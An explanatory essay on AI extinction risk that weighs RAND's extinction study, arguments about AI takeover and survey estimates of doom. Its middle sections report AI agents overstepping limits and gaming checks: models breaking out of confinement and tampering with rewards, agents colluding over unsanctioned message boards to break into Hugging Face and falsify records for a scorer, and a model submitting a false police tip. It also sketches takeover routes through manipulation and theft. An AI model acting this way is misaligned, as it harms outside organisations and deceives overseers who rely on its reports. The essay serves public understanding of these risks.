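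Nielsen says our safety from recipes for ruin depends on four hopes: that none exist, that AI can't find them, that safeguards stop people from getting them out of the AI, and that nobody who gets one is willing and able to use it. He has strong doubts about all four. The third looks especially fragile because AI keeps getting cheaper to build. He points out that GPT-3, an early language model, took a large team and a lot of money, but within a few years small groups were getting better results on modest budgets. A company that builds its AI to refuse dangerous questions can't make later developers do the same.

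### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025, RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which studied specific methods instead of hypothetical ones. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, explains the approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

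The team tried to disprove its own position by examining whether an AI system could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. It did not consider whether a system would want to. Killing most people or causing civilisation to collapse did not count as success.

Nuclear weapons did not meet the test. The RAND report considers three ways AI might bring about their use, summarised in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. According to ABC News, the researchers thought that strict safeguards prevent this "at present", but that the situation could change if governments brought AI into the chain of command.

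Even launching all 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. People are too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Vermeer's team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction by this route.

Pathogens came closer to a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 of eight billion people, a disease would have to kill more than 99.99994%. The team judged that someone could probably design pathogens that were almost always fatal and spread them worldwide, but that isolated communities would be very hard to reach. An AI system would then have to find and kill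 the survivors, even though the people who ran its power stations would be dead. The researchers could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk, and they would not rule it out.

The climate scenario challenged the hypothesis most. Ordinary warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, since some people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though its authors were unsure how AI would help bring it about.

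A few hundred megatons would be expensive to make, although the world produces a greater weight of plastic each year. At an assumed price of one dollar per kilogram, 300 megatons would cost $300 billion, and a factory making a million tonnes a year would need three centuries to produce it. Whoever did this would also have to hide a very large industry from international monitoring. The only scenario that the team called a true extinction threat is therefore among the most expensive imaginable.

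From the three cases, the team worked out what an AI system would need in order to succeed:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The team thinks an AI system that lacked any one of these four capabilities would fail. Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be immensely challenging but that it is "not absurd" to think AI could do it. He also thinks someone could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

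The report says an attacker might combine methods, so that one reached people who had survived another. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. These possibilities make extinction easier to bring about than it looks when each method is considered alone, but the report gives no probability for either.

RAND's study is good evidence that extinction by these three methods would be expensive and difficult, but much weaker evidence about extinction in general. The researchers chose the three threats because people commonly regard them as existential, but a recipe for ruin would by definition be something nobody had thought of. Nielsen makes the related point that no route to extinction that people can describe in detail requires superhuman intelligence.

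He also notes that a fully convincing description would itself be dangerous because it would show readers what to do, which may partly explain why warnings remain vague. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, admitted that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that the arguments are science fiction. Vagueness doesn't prove the warnings wrong, but it isn't evidence for them either. If people can always reply that some unknown method might work, no study of known methods could lower anyone's estimate.

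### The argument from physical limits

In 2023, four AI researchers at Google and Canadian universities, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, made an earlier sceptical argument centred on RAND's fourth requirement, survival without human maintainers. Writing in the magazine Noema, they were responding to the claim that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. They argued that one species can drive another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI does none of these.

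The four researchers argue that AI can't compete with people for resources because people supply everything it runs on. To do without people, it would need automated mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres, along with all the links between them. Robotics advances far more slowly than software, which people can copy almost instantly. A superintelligence would presumably understand its dependence and want to keep people alive. Each step towards full automation would also be what the researchers call a "checkpoint", a chance for people to notice the danger and intervene.

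Richards and colleagues argue that an AI system could kill large numbers of people with weapons of mass destruction only if governments first built weapons that it could control. Likewise, it could add to global warming only if people kept building data centres for it. A superintelligence might manipulate people into helping, so Richards and colleagues recommend work on the manipulation that AI systems and scammers already practise.

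This is a strong argument against a sudden extinction caused by an AI system that aims to survive and still needs human workers. It is weaker if the system can wait until the supply chain no longer needs people. Companies and armies have good reasons to automate that chain whether or not any AI system encourages them, and by the last checkpoint they might depend on automation too heavily to turn back. A system that needed people could also still control them, just as an employer who needs workers can still give them orders. And a human attacker who used AI to find a cheap weapon might not care whether the AI kept running afterwards.

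Robots may also arrive in large numbers before anyone has planned for their misuse. RAND warns in one paper that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It still expects the benefits of robots to outweigh their risks in most settings, and says that existing security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants had to respond to a robot insurgency. The participants wanted tougher infrastructure, rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, and a detailed plan drawn up before the crisis.

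Richards and colleagues argue in Noema that intelligence doesn't decide which species survive. One of their examples is the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period, which probably helped to cause a mass extinction, though plants were less intelligent than many of the animals that died. But this example also supports the other side, because it shows, like Nielsen's bacteria, that something can transform the environment and kill most species without planning anything or controlling any factories.

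### Gaining control before killing anyone

A month after RAND's report came out, the Existential Risk Observatory replied with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, which argues that Vermeer's team studied the wrong step. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. An AI system with that sort of control over humanity could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

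The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. That is roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. The same proportion of today's world population would be about a million people, while RAND's attacker had to kill all eight billion.

The Dutch example shows that a country can surrender after few deaths, but not that conquest takes few resources. Germany could threaten to bomb other Dutch cities because it had already built up an air force and an invading army. An AI system would need comparable power over people before a small attack could frighten them into obedience. Foreign armies also helped the Netherlands regain its independence in 1945, whereas humanity as a whole would have no outside allies.

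The Observatory suggests ways an AI system might gain power without an army. The system might spread persuasive stories through the media until few people wanted to resist. It might also steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do its physical work, which would remove much of the need for capable robots, at least until the work was nearly finished. The Observatory admits that all this is speculative and thinks calculation can do little to settle whether such a takeover is plausible.

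A commenter on the reply objected that control does not make nuclear weapons better at killing everyone, and that the Observatory had changed the subject, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of extinction. The Observatory answered that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, or have weapons built under a false pretext, and that past genocides needed little technology. This answer seems right but incomplete. Isolated communities protect the species from a fast attack, but much less from a ruler who can search for them over centuries.

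RAND and the Observatory disagree less than their conclusions suggest. An AI system that had gained lasting control of the world would already command the physical systems on RAND's list and the people who maintained them. It would have less need to deceive anyone, and plenty of time to build machines to replace its human workers. Of RAND's four requirements, only the objective of extinction would clearly remain to be met. In both accounts, the hard part is gaining that much power, and neither organisation has estimated what it would cost. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Scribner cites, existing systems cannot cause a loss of control.

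An AI takeover, unlike a weapon, might cost little beyond what companies already spend on AI. They spend billions of dollars on advanced systems because they expect to profit from them. If one of those systems seized power, it would use computers, factories and networks that other people had paid for. High prices would still limit the number of developers who could cause a takeover, but that protection weakens as the price of building a given system falls.

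### Mass death and extinction

Most of the obstacles to extinction in RAND's study protect only the last survivors. A disease that killed 10% of humanity would cause 800 million deaths without reaching any isolated islands. One that killed 99% would cause 7.9 billion deaths and leave 80 million people alive. The AI system or human group responsible would not have to hunt down remote communities or keep data centres running after civilisation collapsed. The difficulty of causing extinction is therefore no reassurance about mass death, which forecasters estimate separately.

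Vermeer and the Noema writers both allow that disasters on this scale are possible. Vermeer's team thought a nuclear war started by AI would be cataclysmic even though some people would survive it. According to the Observatory's reading of the full report, the team also found it plausible that various human groups could one day carry out an attack with a new pathogen. In Noema, Richards and colleagues dispute the claim that a rogue superintelligence will kill everyone, but they accept that AI far short of superintelligence could cause massive death through misuse, and they think accidents could kill millions.

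Mass death could still become an existential catastrophe if the survivors never recovered. RAND's test excludes both that outcome and permanent subjection to an AI system, so its result can't be compared directly with a p(doom) that includes them.

On present evidence, a cheap way to cause mass death is more plausible than a cheap way to cause extinction. Mass death needs fewer steps, and advanced AI might supply some of the expertise that attackers now lack. But nobody has shown that a lone attacker could cause even this much harm for a few thousand dollars, and whether a recipe for ruin exists remains an open question about physics. Some precautions make sense either way. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. These measures would make an attack harder for both human groups and AI systems.

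## Whether a catastrophe could be unintended

High prices do little to prevent an accident at a company that can already afford to build advanced AI. Such an accident could become a catastrophe in three ways. An AI system might aim at a harm that no person wanted, or cause one as a side effect of pursuing something else. Or many systems and institutions might produce the harm together without any of them aiming at it.

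Here a system "aims at" an outcome if it chooses actions because they lead to that outcome. A chess program aims at checkmate, whether or not it has feelings about winning. One test for whether a harm is an aim or a side effect is whether the plan would still work without it. A system that kills its operators to stop them switching it off has a plan that depends on disabling them, whereas a system that poisons a river while making steel would make just as much steel if the fish survived. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, as expecting a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations".

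### An AI system that aims at harm

Carlsmith's argument relies on the usual account of how a system could come to aim at harm. Training doesn't set a system's objective directly, so the system may end up with the wrong one, and power helps with almost any objective. A capable enough system can also predict that people might correct it or shut it down. It therefore starts to work against them, and might kill them if that were the most reliable way to stop them from interfering. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of a system whose only objective is a company's revenue. It might serve the company well for a time, then gather enough influence to pursue revenue in blatantly harmful ways.

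Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, set out this case to look for holes in it. She pointed out that a system can push towards a goal without taking every opportunity to achieve it. An ordinary thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees. A system that pursued this goal harder might also control the windows, and an extreme one would build a mining empire to pay for better heating. The danger comes from the extreme systems, but customers have reason to avoid them because they would cause unwelcome surprises long before they threatened the world. Grace expected the market to favor less extreme systems, though still more autonomous ones than would be best for society, because customers don't bear all the harm.

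She also doubts that a slightly wrong objective must be disastrous. People already have different values and mostly tolerate the differences. Image generators learn from examples what faces look like and rarely omit the nose, so a system that learned human values from examples might also come close enough. Grace allows for one exception, because a system that understood its situation and only pretended to have the right values during training could have almost any values.

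Her third doubt is that a system has much reason to accumulate power only if it cares about the distant future. For example, someone in the middle of a timed chess game shouldn't stop to invest in chess research, because the results would come too late to help.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to rely on a simpler objection, that an AI system would have to want things before it could want to kill us. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now says his earlier arguments are among the first that occur to people and already have well-known replies. One such reply is that a chess program beats people without wanting anything in the human sense.

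### Harm as a side effect

A side effect requires less of the AI system, which doesn't have to treat people as obstacles or make any plan about them. Whoever sets a task mentions only some of what they care about. A more capable system finds more ways to do the task, including some that damage things nobody mentioned. Unless its training has given it a reason to avoid that damage, it will choose a harmful method over a harmless one that works slightly less well.

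Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) uses "recklessness" to mean a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow goal, and traces part of it to faulty training. Companies train AI systems on very large numbers of automatically graded tasks, some of which are impossible or can be passed by cheating. A system that cheats on these tasks is rewarded, so training strengthens whatever led it to cheat, and the habit can carry over to other work.

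To test this explanation, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model in 80 environments where models had cheated or where reviewers had found that they could. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its confinement and attacked other companies' systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that faulty training can cause recklessness, although another AI model simulated the outside world and Anthropic doesn't think cheating is the only cause.

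Faults in training environments are hard to avoid. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Some faulty environments still got through, in some cases because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A company can therefore build a reckless system unintentionally if it produces training tasks faster than it can check them.

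### Harm that no single system causes

Harm can also come from the way systems and institutions respond to one another. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over business correspondence and cheap humanoid robots become common assistants. People grow fond of the robots, which gain legal rights in some countries. The robots soon do almost all paid work, and most of the economy consists of machines making things for other machines. Landowners then earn more from solar panels than from crops. People without jobs can't outbid machines for the remaining food, and they have too few votes to change the law. The machines kill some violent protesters, but most people die of hunger or other side effects of the machine economy.

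Crops cover about 16 million square kilometres. Solar farms averaging ten watts per square metre over that area would supply roughly 160 terawatts, so that economy would have to use about eight times as much energy as the world does now. Energy use would reach that level in about 70 years if it grew by 3% a year, or in three years if it doubled annually. Critch and Tsimerman have robots joining the workforce in 2030 but give no date for the end of farming, so their story could fit either pace. Slower growth would give people decades to respond, but food could become too expensive for unemployed people before machines took all the land.

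Critch and Tsimerman also describe a much faster process. Two hostile countries hand their borders over to fleets of drones and program them to retaliate automatically whenever the other side crosses certain lines. Each retaliation crosses another line. Suppose each attack triggers an average of R further attacks, with R below 1. One border violation then leads to an average total of

1 ÷ (1 − R)

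attacks, counting the first. That is two attacks if R is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9 and a hundred if it is 0.99. Above 1, the attacks can keep multiplying until the weapons run out or somebody stops them. Each government might tighten its own rules only slightly, to look tough in negotiations, and together they could push R past 1 without either one having decided on a world war.

The AI systems involved don't need to plan anything. Carlsmith's argument covers only systems that make plans and understand what they would gain from power, but people already have those abilities. An intelligence agency, for example, might have a system that is extraordinarily good at hacking, persuasion and analysis but never sets its own goals. The staff would choose the targets, decide when to act and when to hide, and work out how to respond to opponents. Together they might gain as much power as a system that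 planned for itself, possibly sooner, because the AI would need fewer abilities. If the staff only meant to weaken a foreign rival but ended up making their own government impossible to remove, they could cause an existential catastrophe that none of them intended.

An agency that does the planning for its system differs in practice from a system that plans for itself, even if the agency and its system together could be counted as one of Carlsmith's planning systems. The agency's staff have to communicate with the system and with one another, which investigators could notice, and they can direct only so many systems at once. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010, is an example of this division of labour going partly wrong. Its makers, widely believed to be the American and Israeli governments, did the planning because the worm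 could not. The worm still spread to tens of thousands of computers outside the plant, but it did little harm there because its makers had written it to sabotage only one particular arrangement of equipment.

### Five scenarios sorted by intention

Critch and Tsimerman's stories are part of a classification of omnicide, their term for the killing of all or almost all people. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Gowers recounts that Tsimerman announced immediately afterwards that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Their paper is a response to people who ask "But how?" when they hear warnings about extinction.

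The classification first divides scenarios by whether an intention to kill lay behind the deaths. It then divides the intentional ones by whether the intention belonged to states, other institutions, individuals or an AI system. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first of them, so every possible omnicide belongs to exactly one.

| Who intends to kill | Example | Does any person want almost everyone dead? |
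|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines displace farming and people starve | No |
| States | Automated border defences escalate into a world war | No |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases a pathogen and offers its vaccine as a bargaining chip | Unclear |
| Individuals | Small groups rehearse killing everyone in simulated worlds, then carry it out | Yes |
| AI systems | Two AI systems win a war for control, then use the remaining people as fuel and building material | No |

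Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some people. They borrow this rule from the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who shoots at one person and kills another is still guilty of murder. The doctrine suits a court assigning blame, but it makes unintentional catastrophes look rarer than they are in the paper's own examples. Only the individuals in the fourth row clearly set out to kill everyone. The drone war is intentional under the paper's rule, yet no government in it wanted humanity to die out. Even the AI systems in the last row mainly seek materials, so their killing is close to a side effect.

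The paper's categories cover every case by definition, so their coverage is not evidence of how likely any of them is. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities. They also leave out extinction through falling birth rates and futures in which people survive but permanently lose power.

### Whether an accident could kill everyone

Accidents usually stop before they have done all the damage they could. A leaked virus runs out of people to infect, and a war ends when the armies can no longer fight. Survivors move away, adapt or hide, and in an accident nothing is trying to find them. This reasoning underlies RAND's condition that an AI system would need to aim at extinction to cause it. If killing the last few thousand people takes years of deliberate effort, an accident should not kill everyone.

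But a process can keep going for years because it serves some other purpose. Europeans discovered Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, in the North Pacific in 1741. Fur hunters killed the animals for food, with no interest in wiping them out, and within about 27 years none were left. Still, there were probably only a couple of thousand sea cows, all living around a few islands, whereas eight billion people live almost everywhere. A side effect that killed all of us would have to reach everywhere people can live, as a permanent change to the atmosphere might.

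To cause extinction, an accidental process would also have to continue after most people had died. Richards and colleagues' argument about maintenance supports the sceptics here. If people began to starve while machines still needed human engineers, the machines would break down and the survivors could plant crops again. Critch and Tsimerman's machine economy avoids this problem only because it can already run without people. Accidental extinction therefore seems very unlikely before full automation and much easier to imagine afterwards.

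An accident that fell short of extinction could still be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could never remove the systems that governed them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit known flaws in software. Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving it had succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

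*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs what happened next. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave messages for one another. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read a published description of the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would reject flags obtained this way, so they set out to trick the scorer.

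About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to learn how the scorer worked. They were trying to get past a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test didn't contain. They could have handed in their flags on the first evening.

OpenAI wanted to measure its models' abilities, and no person directed the attack, but the agents broke in deliberately. METR read their chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem, and found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined mainly because they expected the research into cheating to be useful and were inclined to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes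 in a summary with the same title that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, though they put a lot of work into falsifying records for the scorer.

The agents broke in to get a better test score, and any harm to Hugging Face was a side effect. They also worked as a group. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on to others. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached several of the group's milestones.

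The episode weakens Grace's point about short-term goals. Much like her chess player, every agent had a task that would end within days, yet together they gathered tools, information and access to other organisations' computers. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others.

The amount of harm is harder to establish. The agents obtained data from Hugging Face and ran commands on its servers, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded examining the extent of the security breach. A large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face cut the agents off the next day.

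Nobody could have followed all of this as it happened. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July.

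### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases of its Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems. The scan had missed some transcripts, and in August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in from January.

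All four happened during security exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Nobody wanted a break-in, and Claude was trying to solve an exercise. Anthropic suspects that the models saw evidence that their targets were real but interpreted it in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation.

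That excuse does not apply to a test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute itself discovered the behaviour and published it.

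The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) were milder. Claude ran commands on a server it should not have controlled, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and got around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had "minimal real-world impact". It attributes most of them to persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

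The best-documented case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model submitted the form, writing that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the false tip was an unintended result of a gap in the instructions.

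Anthropic noticed the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The tip therefore did not harm the investigation, but neither Anthropic nor the police had stopped it in time.

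### From small accidents to large ones

These incidents show that AI systems from more than one company sometimes take harmful actions in the real world that no person wanted, but not that systems seek lasting power over people. METR (2026) reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish them, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. The attack a month later doesn't clearly change that finding, since the agents were pursuing a test score.

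We also can't reliably estimate from these incidents how often agents in ordinary use will cause similar accidents. The rate in the British test was nine runs out of 43, or 21%. When Anthropic widened its own search to roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds, it found the same four break-ins and nothing else similar or worse, a rate of about one in 120 million. The first rate is 25 million times the second. The British test gave a model internet access, a hacking task and none of the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, while most of the 481 million transcripts offered much less opportunity for a break-in.

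Even if we knew accurately how often small AI accidents happen, we still wouldn't know how often large ones do. Suppose AI accidents cause at least $1 million of damage 100 times a year. If accidents become ten times rarer with every tenfold increase in damage, one causing at least $1 trillion, the threshold in Carlsmith's fourth claim, happens about once in 10,000 years. If they become only about three times rarer, it happens about once a decade. If they become a hundred times rarer, it happens about once in ten billion years.

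Good records could soon show which pattern holds for small accidents, because the three cases would produce about 10, 32 or 1 accidents a year above $10 million. But the pattern may not continue up to $1 trillion. A large accident might frighten governments into shutting systems down, or it might disable whatever had kept earlier accidents small. Forecasters who estimate the chance of larger disasters have to judge whether the pattern will continue, because they can't determine that from the small accidents alone.

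The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a well-documented case of automated systems turning an ordinary event into a market crash. US regulators found that an investment company had used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock index futures. The program set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the futures and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell to almost 1,000 points below its opening level, and shares briefly lost about $1 trillion in value. Each program did roughly what it was designed to do, and none was designed to cause a crash.

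An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Prices began to recover and regained most of their losses within about half an hour. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Even with complete trading records, the causes remained in dispute. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader working from his parents' house in London with placing deceptive orders that had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty the following year.

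The exchange had installed its safeguard in advance, and the safeguard worked within seconds. Officials could also undo many of the trades, but deaths from a leaked pathogen would be irreversible. The trading programs did nothing to avoid the pause, whereas the agents in July 2026 spent days trying to defeat a check they only imagined. To estimate how often small AI accidents will become large ones, researchers would need to know what stopped each small one. METR could not find out what stopped many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

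## What surveys of AI researchers found

We can't infer from small accidents how often large ones will happen, so any numerical estimate has to rely on judgment, and AI researchers are an obvious group to ask. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds of its survey of these researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round is the usual source for the claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction, but the question covered more than extinction, and the average answer was 16%.

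For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 addresses didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered. The team paid respondents $50 for roughly 16 minutes' work because a trial had shown that payment brought in more replies. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting mainly people who were worried about AI.

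In a general question, every respondent had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Nearly all of them then got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. In each, they gave the probability of a named cause leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is very close to an existential catastrophe. The wording of the cause and the deadline varied, according to the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

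| Version | Distinctive wording | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Plain | "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Hundred-year | "future AI advances" and "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

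### The median and the mean

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. Suppose seven researchers answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 75%. The median is 5%, with three answers below it and three above. The mean is 113 ÷ 7, or about 16%, and the highest answer accounts for two thirds of it. Changing that answer to 20% would lower the mean to about 8%, and changing it to 99% would raise the mean to nearly 20%, but the median would stay at 5% in both cases.

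The actual answers to the plain version of the question are distributed in much the same way. The median describes the researcher in the middle, while the mean gives a lot of weight to a pessimistic minority. The ordinary mean suits one person's uncertainty about a risk, but it is right for a group only if you think each member is equally likely to have the correct view, including those who answered 0% or 99%. I wouldn't assume that, but the median ignores how worried the pessimists are, which isn't obviously better.

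The researchers disagreed widely, which neither average shows. Answers to the plain version had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 23 percentage points, which is larger than their mean.

### How wording changes the answers

Losing control of AI systems is one way future AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from loss of control can't be more likely than one from AI advances of any kind. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave a mean estimate 3.2 percentage points higher than those asked about AI advances in general, and a median twice as high. The two groups were randomly assigned, and chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. In 2022, the mean was also higher for loss of control, at 20.5% compared with 15.7%.

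People often judge a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it when the description gives them something definite to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those who read about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave it a higher probability than others gave to a break for any reason. A survey question that mentions loss of control may raise estimates in the same way, by giving respondents a story to imagine.

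The choice of question version has affected public debate. In a widely watched 2023 talk, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct from an inability to control AI. They took the figure from the loss-of-control version of the question in the 2022 survey, which only 162 people answered, and left out its words about disempowerment. The median answer to the plain version that year was 5%.

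Adding a deadline made less difference. The mean estimate was 14.4% for the next hundred years, compared with 16.2% with no time limit, a gap that could be due to chance. Respondents may have expected nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

The general version is harder to reconcile with the others. Its worst category covers any extremely bad result, including extinction, and respondents had to assume that machines would surpass people at everything. Both features should raise the probability, but the mean was only 9%. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have reminded them to leave room for the good ones.

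The forecasts of when AI would reach human level were even less consistent. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

The largest wording effect on record comes from members of the public. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Others first saw the odds of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that the first figure is 750,000 times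 the second.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that something similar could affect AI researchers, but they expect people with more mathematical training to be less affected. They add that respondents who had thought more about the issue gave higher estimates. On the direct questions, the median was 9% for those who had thought about it a lot and 5% for those who had thought about it little. This is only weak reassurance, because people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject. Giving AI researchers the "1 in X" version would show whether they are affected.

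### Why rounding matters

People usually choose numbers like 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% rather than 7% or 13%, and the spread of the answers fits this habit. On the plain version of the question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points, which is consistent with a range of 1% to 20%. On the loss-of-control version, it spanned 29 points, which is consistent with 1% to 30%.

Because so many answers fall on a few round numbers, a small change in the answers can move the median from one to the next. About 620 of the 1,321 people who answered the plain version gave 10% or more. If roughly 40 people who wrote 5% had written 10% instead, the median would have doubled to 10%, while the mean would have risen by less than 0.2 points. The difference between medians of 5% and 10% therefore means much less than it appears to.

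Rounding also makes it important to say whether a group includes the people who answered exactly 10%. Grace and colleagues write at one point that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. That can't be right for the loss-of-control version, because its median answer was 10%, and the median would have been higher if 51% had answered above 10%. Their chart correctly labels the group "10% or higher".

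Rounding can distort answers more at the bottom of the scale. Someone who believes the risk is 1 in 10,000 might write 1%, which overstates their view a hundredfold, or 0%, which means they think it can't happen. For eight billion people, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths and a 10% chance to 800 million, though both percentages look small.

### Who answered

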